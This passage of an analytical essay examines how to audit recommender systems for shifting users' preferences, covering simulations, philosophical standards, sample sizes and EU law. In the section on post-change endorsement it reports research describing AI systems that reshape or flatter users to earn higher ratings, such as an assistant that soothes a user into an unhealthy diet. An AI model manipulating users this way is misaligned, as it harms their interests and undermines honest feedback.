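The study also has no comparison feed. Readers' habits, the books on sale and the reasons people post ratings all changed over those twenty years, and any of these changes could have raised the barrier even if the recommender had no effect. In addition, the metric can be computed only for people who left a category. If a recommender kept thriller readers on thrillers permanently, they would drop out of the data, and the measured barrier could fall.

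### Language models as users

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to simulate users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) created simulated shoppers from real Amazon histories, about 5,000 for office products and 20,000 for toys. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper picked one of five recommended products, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on all the shoppers' choices. Every five rounds, the language model rewrote each shopper's profile based on the products that shopper had picked.

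Recommendations generally narrowed, but less under generative recommenders than under older designs. With office products, the average overlap between two shoppers' lists ended at 0.223 for one of the older systems and at 0.064 for a version of OneRec, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues trained that version without reinforcement learning, so the comparison provides little evidence about long-horizon incentives. They also measured only the recommendations, not the shoppers' preferences. Comparing the rewritten profiles under different feeds would come closer to measuring an induced shift, but the result would depend on how the language model is prompted to revise a profile.

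In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) compare simulated users with real people. They give each simulated user a daily schedule, so that the user might look for a film after work or shop before a trip. When simulated users were given sets of films, half of which their real counterparts had watched, they sorted the watched from the unwatched with 82 per cent accuracy. The researchers also checked their simulated users against real A/B tests, and used them to choose recommender settings that then raised engagement among real users. These results are useful evidence that simulated users can predict engagement, but they do not show whether simulated users' tastes change as real people's do.

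Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt such estimates in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*. Simulators often include an "activity" trait, which is supposed to affect only how long a user browses. The researchers raised this trait from low to high in simulated users based on MovieLens data, without changing the users' tastes. In one simulator, average satisfaction with the same kind of list rose from 3.18 to 7.44. Highly active users gave 6.51 to a list in which nine out of ten items were poor matches, about twice the 3.18 that less active users gave the better list. Among real MovieLens users, by contrast, more active users tend to give lower ratings.

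Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the language model how well each page matched the person's past interests before it decided whether to continue. But an auditor who used the original simulator could easily mistake the effect of an instruction to keep browsing for a broadening of taste. Two recent language models also made choices that no random utility model could generate, which is another reason not to fit a logit rule to their clicks and treat the result as a preference.

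An auditor could test any of these simulators against a randomised experiment. The simulator would predict how two groups with different feeds would choose from a common test menu, and the platform would then run the experiment on a small number of real users. None of the studies above made this comparison. A correct prediction would show that the simulator can forecast how a feed changes later choices, though the auditor would still need the information and washout tests to tell whether users' tastes had changed or only their knowledge.

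## Which changes of preference should count against a recommender?

A change in what someone likes is not bad in itself. People acquire many of their tastes by trying things, such as opera or running. A platform also could not avoid all influence by switching to a different feed. A random feed shows people things they would never have looked for, and a chronological feed steers them towards whatever the accounts they follow post most. An auditor who has measured an induced shift therefore still needs a standard for deciding whether it counts against the recommender.

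Suppose two viewers, Ruth and Colin, join the same app in January and mostly watch football. The same ranking system, trained to increase return visits, gradually fills Ruth's feed with opera and Colin's with outrage videos. In January, Ruth picks opera over football on 10 per cent of test menus, and Colin picks outrage videos over football on 10 per cent of his. By July both figures are 60 per cent. The auditor also knows that a random feed would have raised both to 15 per cent. The two shifts are therefore the same size, whether the auditor measures them from the viewers' initial preferences (50 points) or from what the random feed would have produced (45 points). Yet many people would be pleased for Ruth and worried about Colin.

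Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why an auditor can't settle this question from the numbers. They describe a person's preferences at each moment by a reward function, a formula that scores a system's actions as that person would score them at the time. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if the system showed him some. He scores the first exposure at −100 and, once he believes, each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the sum of these scores will convert him.

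Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. If the system shows Bob operas, and the first bores him but the rest delight him, the system seems to have benefited him.

### The preferences a person started with

Judging a recommender by a viewer's initial preferences prevents it from earning approval by changing those preferences. Colin disliked outrage in January, so showing him outrage counts against the recommender even if he later comes to enjoy it. But by this standard Ruth's new taste for opera counts against the recommender just as heavily, and almost any education would be judged a harm too.

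In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a more serious case. A group of women did not think they were malnourished or that their living conditions were unsanitary, because they knew no other way to live. After a government programme raised their awareness, they were much less content and began to demand clean water and electricity. Judged by their initial preferences, the programme had mainly made them dissatisfied.

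Initial preferences also depend on when the record starts. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, serving those preferences will keep him a believer and pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". An audit that began in July would likewise treat Colin's craving for outrage as his starting point and count a feed that weaned him off it as harmful.

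Serving someone's initial preferences can even change those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, but he then dislikes it and scores each further step at −10.

### The preferences another feed would have produced

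A comparison feed accounts for preference changes that would have happened anyway. If Colin would have become somewhat keener on outrage during an election year whatever he watched, only the rest of his shift counts against the recommender. The comparison feed is one of the baselines in the safe-shift metric described earlier.

Such a baseline can also reveal the effects of what a feed leaves out. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences that adjust to what is possible "adaptive", and asks why a just society should aim to satisfy wants that a lack of options may have shaped. The fox would say he loses nothing when someone keeps him from the grapes, but he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them.

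Ruth came to love opera and Colin came to crave outrage, both of which their feeds offered in abundance, so neither case is sour grapes. But suppose the feed also stopped showing Ruth news, and she now says that news is boring. Her log would contain no sign of a loss. An auditor could test whether she had lost interest by offering a menu that includes news to her and to viewers whose feeds had kept it.

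In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey distinguishes several changes that might look alike in such a log. Ruth might have sensibly stopped wanting what she could not get, as the Stoics advised. She might have reached a false belief about the news, as the fox did about the grapes. She might still want news but have given up asking, because nothing she pressed in the app made any difference. Or she might have got into the habit of dwelling on its faults. Breakey suggests that people can easily drop this last kind of dislike once the thing becomes available, so restoring news to her feed would help to identify it.

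The comparison-feed test also has counterexamples. A random feed would have left Ruth at 15 per cent, so 45 points of her new liking for opera count against the recommender. For Colin, suppose the comparison is life without the app, and that his friends would have sent him enough outrage videos to bring him to 80 per cent. A recommender that brought him only to 60 would be 20 points from the baseline, even though it had protected him. The auditor needs some other standard to call that an improvement.

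Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's preferences change over time with a system and how they would change if the system did nothing. They concede that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice. On an app, it could mean a random feed, a chronological one or a blank screen, and each would affect people differently. A stricter rule would forbid all influence and choose the best policy that meets this condition. In most of their examples, the only policy that met it was doing nothing.

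### The preferences an informed person would hold

Ruth had never watched an opera before January, so her 10 per cent may have reflected ignorance. This standard counts against the recommender the difference between what she wants now and what she would want if she knew enough about the options. It is appealing because it treats the discovery of a real taste as a benefit.

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose true tastes never change but who has to learn them from experience. A provider chooses what she experiences, and in what combinations. Her enjoyment of a mixture x is

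u = α + x · β + ε

Here β lists her true tastes, α is a baseline she knows, and ε is luck. After each experience she re-estimates β from everything she has tried, using least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data. Her estimates change when her enjoyment differs from what she expected, and which ones change depends on the mix of her past experiences.

Suppose Colin's true tastes are 1 for outrage and 3 for comedy, with a baseline of zero. He has tried each once on its own, on a lucky evening for outrage and an unlucky one for comedy, and now estimates both at 2. The app can then affect what he learns in three ways:

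| Next evening's feed | Expected enjoyment | Average actual enjoyment | New estimate for outrage | New estimate for comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part outrage | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| One part of each | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One part outrage, two parts comedy | 6 | 7 | 2.17 | 2.33 |

Outrage on its own disappoints him and brings his estimate closer to the truth. With equal parts, his two errors cancel out, so on average he learns nothing however often he watches. The last mixture is better than he expected because of the comedy, but he can't tell which part made it better, so he gives outrage some of the credit and overrates it even more.

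A surprise can also change a viewer's opinion of things he has not just watched. In an example by Della Lena and colleagues, a consumer has tried each of four goods once alone, and has also tried the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. She then tries the first good alone and enjoys it one unit more than expected. Her estimate for it rises by 0.38. Her estimate for the second falls by 0.15, because she now gives it less credit for the occasions when she had both. Her estimate for the third rises by 0.06, and her estimate for the fourth falls by 0.03.

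Della Lena and colleagues prove that the consumer learns all her tastes in the long run only if her experiences keep adding information about every good and every combination. For mixtures of a standard size, she learns fastest over many experiences when each good is offered alone and equally often. After t experiences with n goods, the total expected squared error is then σ²n²/t, where σ² is the variance of luck. Breaking up the combinations that already dominate her history speeds up her learning. A provider who does not know her errors can slow her down most by repeating those combinations, much like a feed that keeps promoting whatever is already popular.

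Whether a provider helps a customer learn her own tastes can depend on profit. Della Lena and colleagues consider a monopolist who knows both the customer's true tastes and her mistaken estimates of them, and who cares mostly about later sales. Suppose the product she currently overrates would earn the monopolist 4, and a better product would earn 5 if she knew its true value. The monopolist will then help her discover the better product, but if that product would earn only 3, the monopolist will choose experiences that preserve her mistake.

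The model assumes that true tastes are fixed, so every apparent change of taste is a change of belief. It therefore shows how a feed could help people learn their tastes or keep them mistaken about them, but not how often real feeds do either. Della Lena and colleagues also apply the model to box-office data from 680 films, but only as an illustration.

Tests that separate learning from taste could provide some of the missing evidence. If viewers like Ruth who had a different feed pick opera 55 per cent of the time after sampling a few performances, only 5 points of her shift count against the recommender. If Colin goes from picking outrage 60 per cent of the time to 20 per cent after watching it without the comedy that usually came with it, then by this standard 40 points of his shift were an error that the feed had sustained.

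It is hard to say how much experience makes someone informed, because the experience may create the taste it was supposed to reveal. Mongin's (1991) study of Elster's work, *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, gives the example of a farmer who has worked in the city and returns to the countryside out of nostalgia. He may have learned which life suits him, or he may be hooked on the life he was used to. A well-informed person can also have a taste that harms her. If Colin knew everything about outrage videos and still craved them, as a smoker may know everything about cigarettes, this standard would give the auditor no reason to object.

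### Asking people before the change

In January, Ruth could have preferred football to opera and still wanted to become someone who enjoys opera. Philosophers call this a second-order preference, a preference about one's own preferences. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes that economists use data on such preferences to assess welfare, because people identify with some changes in themselves and not with others. If, before the recommender changed either of them, Ruth had welcomed the idea of loving opera and Colin had been appalled by the idea of craving outrage, the auditor would have a reason to treat their equal shifts differently. The recommender could not yet have shaped those reactions.

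But people may find it hard to judge a life they have never known. Mongin raises this objection to Elster's discussion of the Industrial Revolution, which compares how people would have ranked pre-industrial and industrial society before and after the change. The comparison requires people before the change to have had a "premonition of the society to come". Ruth faces a smaller version of the problem if she has never heard an opera.

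Second-order preferences can themselves result from a bad upbringing. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) cites the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. It is far from clear that she would be more autonomous if that wish came true.

The answer people give beforehand may also take account of the preferences they expect to have. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called "mindset flexibility" determines how much weight a person gives to the worldview she expects to have, compared with her present one. Suppose Ruth values an evening of football at 3 under either worldview, and an evening of opera at 1 now and 5 after the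 change. If she gives a weight of w to her future worldview, opera is worth

(1 − w) × 1 + w × 5 = 1 + 4w

She will welcome the change if w is above one half, and so will Colin if the numbers for outrage are the same. So a sufficiently flexible person may approve in advance of a change that most people would regret, because she already counts the enjoyment she would have after changing.

### Asking people after the change

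By July, Ruth knows both football and opera, so she can compare them, which she could not do in January. This is the best argument for asking people afterwards. Breakey reports a similar defence of adaptive preferences by the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who considers such a preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however she acquired it.

However, Colin may endorse his new taste too. He says in July that the outrage videos have opened his eyes, but by then the recommender has changed both his taste and how he judges it. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to keep to her plan. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet, though she might have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

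Training a recommender on such judgements rewards it for turning people into favourable judges. Suppose it can either serve Colin's taste for football, in which case he would rate his feed 7 out of 10 in July, or turn him into an outrage fan who would rate it 9. It would get the higher rating by changing him. Carroll and colleagues call this a "carte blanche" for influence, and see a similar incentive when developers train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, since flattery can raise the rating.

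Elster considers an extreme case in which people's preferences adapt without limit, so they are satisfied whatever anyone does. Surveying users' satisfaction would then not help a platform choose which feed to show. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* makes a related point about preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. One can satisfy people's preferences by changing the world to fit them or by changing the preferences themselves, and satisfaction alone may not distinguish good changes of preference from bad ones.

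An auditor might try to avoid favouring either January or July by counting only what the person chose consistently. Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference* proposes such a rule. Roughly, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. No other welfare criterion ranks more pairs of options without overruling the person's choices. But Ruth usually chose football in January and opera in July, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Nor does it rank football against outrage for Colin. The rule would rank nothing if applied directly to choices from a logit model, because everyone in such a model occasionally picks every option.

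Carroll and colleagues consider a similar rule for whole systems. A system passes if, under every set of preferences the person could come to have, they would rank it at least as high as having no system. This protects the January viewer as well as the July one, and it would allow influence that both consider beneficial. In Bob's case, however, the only option that passes is to do nothing.

### Judging how the recommender did it

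All these standards depend on what a person ends up wanting, or on whether she approves of it. An auditor could instead ask whether the recommender changed her preferences by acceptable means. Elster objects to sour grapes partly for this kind of reason, because the fox's desires change without his being aware of it. Elster sees nothing wrong with "character planning", in which someone recognises the limits of her situation and consciously reshapes what she wants.

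Colburn agrees with Elster about the two cases but finds his explanations of the difference unsatisfactory. Both kinds of change have causes, so the difference can't be that only one is caused. It also can't be that only one is unconscious, because people seldom cultivate hunger or sleepiness on purpose. Colburn argues instead that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox, for example, could hardly go on believing the grapes are sour if he admitted that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

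Ruth could still love opera after learning that the app kept showing it to her because it brought her back. Colin might lose interest in the outrage once he learned that the comedy had made it seem enjoyable. If so, only the influence on Colin was covert. But an auditor who judges the ranking system as a whole will find that it treated Ruth as badly as Colin, because it had the same objective for both viewers and gave neither an explanation.

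This standard does not require the auditor to decide which tastes are good, and the auditor can inspect some of the evidence, such as captions, disclosures and the rewards used in training. The standard's weakness is that honest means can have bad results. Colin might have subscribed to a clearly labelled outrage channel, known exactly why the app recommended it, and still come to crave it.

Bad means can also produce a taste worth keeping. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She now loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her. This is a good reason to respect her preference, but it does not excuse her parents. Similarly, if an app had tricked Ruth into watching opera, the trick would count against the recommender even if the app should keep offering her opera.

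### Where the verdicts part

Suppose that Ruth would have welcomed her change in advance and Colin would not, and that both endorse it afterwards. With the other facts above, the standards give these verdicts:

| Standard | Ruth and opera | Colin and outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 50 points count against it | 50 points count against it |
| Random comparison feed | 45 points count against it | 45 points count against it |
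| Informed preferences | 5 points count against it | 40 points count against it |
| Endorsed beforehand | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Endorsed afterwards | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Same choice before and after | No verdict | No verdict |
| No covert influence on the viewer | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

The auditor's measurements are the same in every row. There are facts about how people would choose after a specified feed, how far a specified trial or piece of information would change those choices, what people said about the change in January and July, and whether an outrage video had a misleading caption. Experiments can estimate the effects of feeds and information for groups of people, though seldom for one viewer.

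No experiment can determine which feed is a fair comparison, how much experience makes a person informed, or whether a viewer's January or July preferences should take priority, because these are partly moral choices. Even when Carroll and colleagues assumed that the preferences people might have, and how those preferences change, were fully known, they found a serious flaw in each of the eight objectives they compared.

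Some verdicts are still less arbitrary than others. The case against the recommender is much stronger for Colin's shift than for Ruth's. Colin's shift fails by standards that have quite different weaknesses, and the only clear approval comes from a judge whose preferences the recommender helped to shape. The main objections to Ruth's shift come from standards that would count almost any new taste against a recommender.

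## What would an audit require, and who could run one?

An auditor has to choose which tastes and comparison feeds to test before collecting data, because testing enough of them will turn up a preference shift by chance. For example, testing all 38 of Kuaishou's video categories at the usual 5 per cent significance level would produce about two false alarms even if the feed had not changed any preferences.

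Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video app is giving people a taste for outrage videos. The audit could run as follows:

1. Write down the preference (here, the share of people who pick an outrage video over a cooking lesson on a fixed test menu), the comparison feed, the length of the test and the smallest shift worth detecting. The comparison feed is partly a moral choice, so publish the reasons for it.
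2. Before any feed changes, give everyone the test menu and ask them what they want from the app, including which new tastes they would welcome.
3. Assign people at random to the current feed or the comparison feed for about three months. Train each system only on its own group's data.
4. Log every menu, the position of each item, the version of the ranking system and the probability with which the system chose that menu.
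5. Show both groups the same test menu, with full previews for a random half of each group. Invite everyone originally assigned, including people who have deleted the app.
6. Give both groups the same unpersonalised feed for a washout of several weeks, then repeat the test menu and the questions.
7. Report the shift with its margin of error, and give a range instead of a single figure wherever an assumption fails.

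The probabilities in step 4 are easy to overlook, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them once engineers have retrained the system. Another analyst can use them to reweight the log and check the result.

### How many people?

The size of the audit depends mainly on the smallest shift it has to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise, each group needs about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

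people, where p is the comparison group's share and d is the rise. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the 80 per cent chance of success.

Detecting a rise from 30 to 31 per cent therefore takes 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.01² = 33,600 people per group. Detecting a rise to 40 per cent takes only 336, or about 355 by a more exact formula.

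Testing people before their feeds change can reduce these numbers. If their answers before and after the change have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the number of people needed in each group from 33,600 to about 17,100. Randomising clusters of similar users increases the numbers. With 1,000 people in each cluster and a correlation of only 0.01 between choices within a cluster, each group needs about 369,000 people without that adjustment.

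Separating taste from knowledge also requires a large sample. In the earlier example, previews narrowed the gap between the groups from ten points to four. Detecting that narrowing takes about 4,000 people per feed, more than ten times as many as detecting the ten-point gap.

Recruiting more people cannot make up for those who never take the final test. If 5 per cent of each group misses it, a measured rise from 30 to 31 per cent could be a true shift of anywhere from −4 to +6 points. With a measured rise from 30 to 40 per cent, the true shift would still be a rise, of between 4.5 and 14.5 points.

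### When measures disagree

Stated preferences give the auditor a second measure, but they often differ from behaviour. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* examines a news app in which the category a reader clicked most was among her stated interests 77 per cent of the time. When the stated interests were shuffled at random among readers, the figure was still 62 per cent, so most of the agreement came from categories that are popular with nearly everyone.

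The same audit found that only 11.3 per cent of clicks were on articles in the reader's recommendation list for that day, against 9.1 per cent expected by chance from the pool of articles recommended that day. About 65 per cent of all clicks came through headline sections. An auditor who treated every click as a response to the recommender would probably greatly overstate its effect.

The choice of measure also affected how varied the app looked. The largest category made up 37 per cent of recommendations but 69 per cent of clicks. These figures describe exposure and behaviour. The audit did not change anyone's feed, so it could not test whether the recommendations had affected what readers wanted.

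In *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask when several imperfect measures can reveal something about a preference that nobody observes directly. Each measure estimates how much a fact about a user, such as how varied her purchases are, counts towards a taste for something such as jazz. They prove that if more than half of the measures are unbiased, the median is correct however wrong the others are. If half or more could be biased, two different true values can produce the same measurements, and no method can tell which value is correct.

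The same reasoning applies to measures of a preference shift. Suppose an auditor measures the rise in people's taste for outrage with a test menu, a survey and a diary, and gets 10, 8 and −3 points on a common scale. If she has good reason to believe that at least two of the three are within 2 points of the truth, the rise must be between 8 and 10 points. If she can vouch for only one, without knowing which, a fall of 1 to 5 points is also possible, so she should not say whether the taste rose or fell. If she believes that all three are within 2 points of the truth, she must be wrong, because no value is that close to all of them.

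Agreement between the measures would not prove them accurate, because they could share a bias. Zhang and colleagues therefore require outside evidence of the measures' accuracy. When they halved the margin of error they allowed for in a test with known answers, their ranges contained the true answer in only 12 to 23 per cent of cases.

They also tried the method on the music reviews of 1,000 Amazon customers, using one measure of behaviour and two profiles written by language models. The method abstained in 98.5 to 99.5 per cent of cases even when they assumed that all three measures were sound, and in at least 99.8 per cent when they allowed for one bad measure. Both profiles were based on the same customer history, so they could easily have contained the same mistakes. An auditor would do better with measures that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a test menu and a survey.

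### Who could carry it out?

| Type of audit | What it can identify | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Platform experiment | Induced shifts, including small ones | The platform chooses the question and what to publish |
| Test ordered by a regulator | The same, with an independent design | EU law gives no express power to order one |
| Reranking by browser extension | Effects of a changed feed on attitudes or test-menu choices | Small groups of volunteers; does not reach phone apps |
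| Data donation | What real people saw and did | No random assignment |
| Automated accounts | How the recommender responds to behaviour | No tastes to shift |

Platforms have sometimes already completed much of the first half of the protocol. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes how Twitter kept a control group off the personalised timeline it introduced in 2016. Researchers at the company later compared the two groups and found that the personalised timeline amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than left-wing ones. They didn't measure how the timeline affected the people who used it. They could have measured the effect of years of personalisation on taste by giving both groups the same test menu, provided they could also reach people who had left.

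Browser extensions let outsiders randomise feeds without the platform's help, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X. But their study had about 300 people in each group, and a study of that size could reliably detect only shifts of about ten points or more on a test menu. The platform's recommender also keeps learning from how people respond to the altered feed.

Data donation, in which people share records of what a platform showed them, is better suited to describing exposure. Meßmer and Degeling cite a German project that studied YouTube's recommendations before the 2021 election. It recruited donors through public channels, so it reached some kinds of people more easily than others. Donors also often cannot supply the complete history of an old account, which an auditor would need to see what the recommender had shown them from the start.

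### Accounts without tastes

An auditor can use automated accounts that imitate people, or "sock puppets", to see what a platform recommends. One study that Meßmer and Degeling cite trained 100,000 of these accounts on YouTube by having each watch 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. It found that the recommendations led accounts, especially right-leaning ones, towards increasingly radical videos.

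*AuditAgent*, by Su, Chen and colleagues, uses language models to make such accounts behave more like people. Each account searches, scrolls and likes according to a list of interests. To test for a filter bubble, the system counts the recommended items on a topic before and after the account watches items on that topic, and divides the increase by the total number of recommendations. If cooking videos went from 20 to 80 and the total was 200, the result would be 0.3. The system reports a filter bubble if the result exceeds a threshold that the auditor sets.

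Creating identical accounts is a good way to reveal targeting. An auditor can have a random half of them watch cooking lessons and attribute any consistent difference between the feeds to that viewing. With real viewers, the difference could also reflect age, location or years of earlier choices.

An audit with automated accounts cannot reveal a change in taste, because the auditor writes each account's interests into its instructions. An account that watches 500 outrage videos may get a very different feed, but its instructions stay the same. The auditor could program its interests to change with exposure, but she would then measure the effect of her own rule, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans did when they assumed that opposing articles polarise readers. Such an audit can still show what a feed might expose people to, which helps auditors decide what to test on real users.

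### What EU law lets outsiders demand

The main European law on recommenders is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to "systemic risks", which include harm to users' well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks effectively.

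Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The detailed rules, on the legal site Eurlexa, count "testing performed" as audit evidence, so an auditor may run tests. But the audit is meant to check compliance with the Act, and a platform might pass without anyone measuring whether its feed changed what people want.

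Academic researchers have a separate route to evidence. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how they can obtain a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, which normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.

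The rules mention data that an audit would need, including each person's history of exposure and engagement, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. A platform cannot automatically refuse access on commercial grounds, although the regulator may impose stricter security conditions. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator CnaM, describes a simpler process for data that is already public, but an auditor cannot tell from public posts what each person saw.

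These rules cover data that a platform holds, and a platform can object that the requested data does not exist. A researcher could therefore ask for the results of a preference test that a platform has already run, but could not use the rules to make the platform run one. Neither these rules nor the rules on yearly audits give outsiders an express power to require a randomised feed.

That could reward a platform for not testing, since it would have nothing to disclose. But the duty to assess risks gives platforms a reason to test, because a regulator can treat a lack of evidence as a failure to assess those risks properly. The European Commission's recent case against TikTok is based partly on such a claim.

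Two other provisions let outsiders partly get around the problem. Article 38, also reprinted by Prighter, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to let people switch easily between the available options. A researcher could therefore pay a random half of a group of volunteers to switch, much as Gauthier and colleagues paid people to stay on one of X's two feeds.

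Some volunteers would ignore the request. Suppose the payment raises the share of people using the unprofiled feed from 5 to 65 per cent, and the test menu shows a 3-point difference between the two halves. If the payment affects people only by getting them to switch, the effect of switching on those who switched because of the payment is 3/0.6 = 5 points. The researcher would need almost three times as many people as if everyone complied. The test would also measure only the effect of leaving a personalised feed, and the experiment on X suggests that leaving may not undo the effects of joining.

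### The case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Act by failing to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. The Commission is concerned that the feed responds to interest in subjects such as sadness or body image by showing more of the same (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). It has not made a final decision. If it confirms the breach, it could fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

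The Commission objects partly to how TikTok infers preferences. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that when someone repeatedly watches distressing videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". Chan's *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what people explicitly say they want. That would help people who cannot look away from videos they dislike, but it would do less for people whose feeds had already changed what they say they want.

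TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The Commission says these controls do not work well enough. In its view, refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

Investigators studied internal documents and about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Officials said they had not needed the exact algorithm. Such evidence can support a finding about repeated exposure and its risks, but it cannot establish that users' tastes changed.

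The Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. TikTok can examine the evidence against it, but outside researchers cannot repeat the tests. This secrecy conflicts with Meßmer and Degeling's recommendation that audit reports contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

TikTok's risk assessment also leaves the question of preferences open. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok accepts in its 2025 report that repeated viewing can harm people even when each video is within the rules. Its main safeguard is to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row. But TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos removed for breaking the rules, which don't measure repetition among permitted videos. It also evaluates its user controls by how many people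 use them, not by whether they work.

An earlier preliminary finding, in February, concerned addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's argument that endless scrolling can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account of its platform "categorically false". The behaviour the Commission describes is closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness than to a change in taste, since a person can scroll on autopilot through videos she has never liked.

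No published audit under the Act appears to have randomised feeds and then tested people's preferences. New laws may change feeds before anyone runs such an audit. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children, and a planned Digital Fairness Act may require platforms to let users turn off autoplay and infinite scroll.

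### Consent, cost and "audit-washing"

Randomising a feed raises ethical problems when one version may be harmful. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had left a control group of about 10 per cent of users without a feature meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not establish that the feature would have saved him, but it shows the possible danger of withholding a safeguard to measure its effect. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from TikTok.

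An auditor can reduce the danger by testing a milder feed against the existing one, so that nobody sees more harmful material than usual. She can also ask for consent, check on people's well-being during the test and stop early if one group is doing worse. But people who consent may differ from other users, and if she leaves out children or people in distress, she would learn nothing about the users regulators worry about most.

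For a large platform, the financial cost would be small. If 33,600 people on a platform with 400 million daily users received random recommendations and engaged 16 per cent less, as in the Netflix simulation, total engagement would fall by about 0.001 per cent. An outside researcher who paid $50 to each person in two groups of that size would need almost $3.4 million.

Privacy is harder to protect, because a complete log could reveal someone's illness, religion or sexuality. Under the European Commission's data-access rules, a regulator can require researchers to work inside a secure system that records who uses the data. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing only aggregate results. Aggregate results are enough for this kind of audit, because the public does not need to know how any one person chose.

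An audit that looks careful can also make a poor practice seem respectable, which Meßmer and Degeling call "audit-washing". They mention an audit of Pymetrics's hiring software, whose critics objected that the company had funded the researchers and that the study covered only technical questions. Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act carry a similar risk because the platform pays for them.

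A platform could truthfully report no significant effect on preferences simply by running too small a test. If 30 per cent of people in each of two groups of 336 picked outrage, the result would still be compatible with a shift of almost 7 percentage points in either direction. An outside reader could see this weakness only if the platform also published the margin of error and the smallest shift the test was designed to detect.
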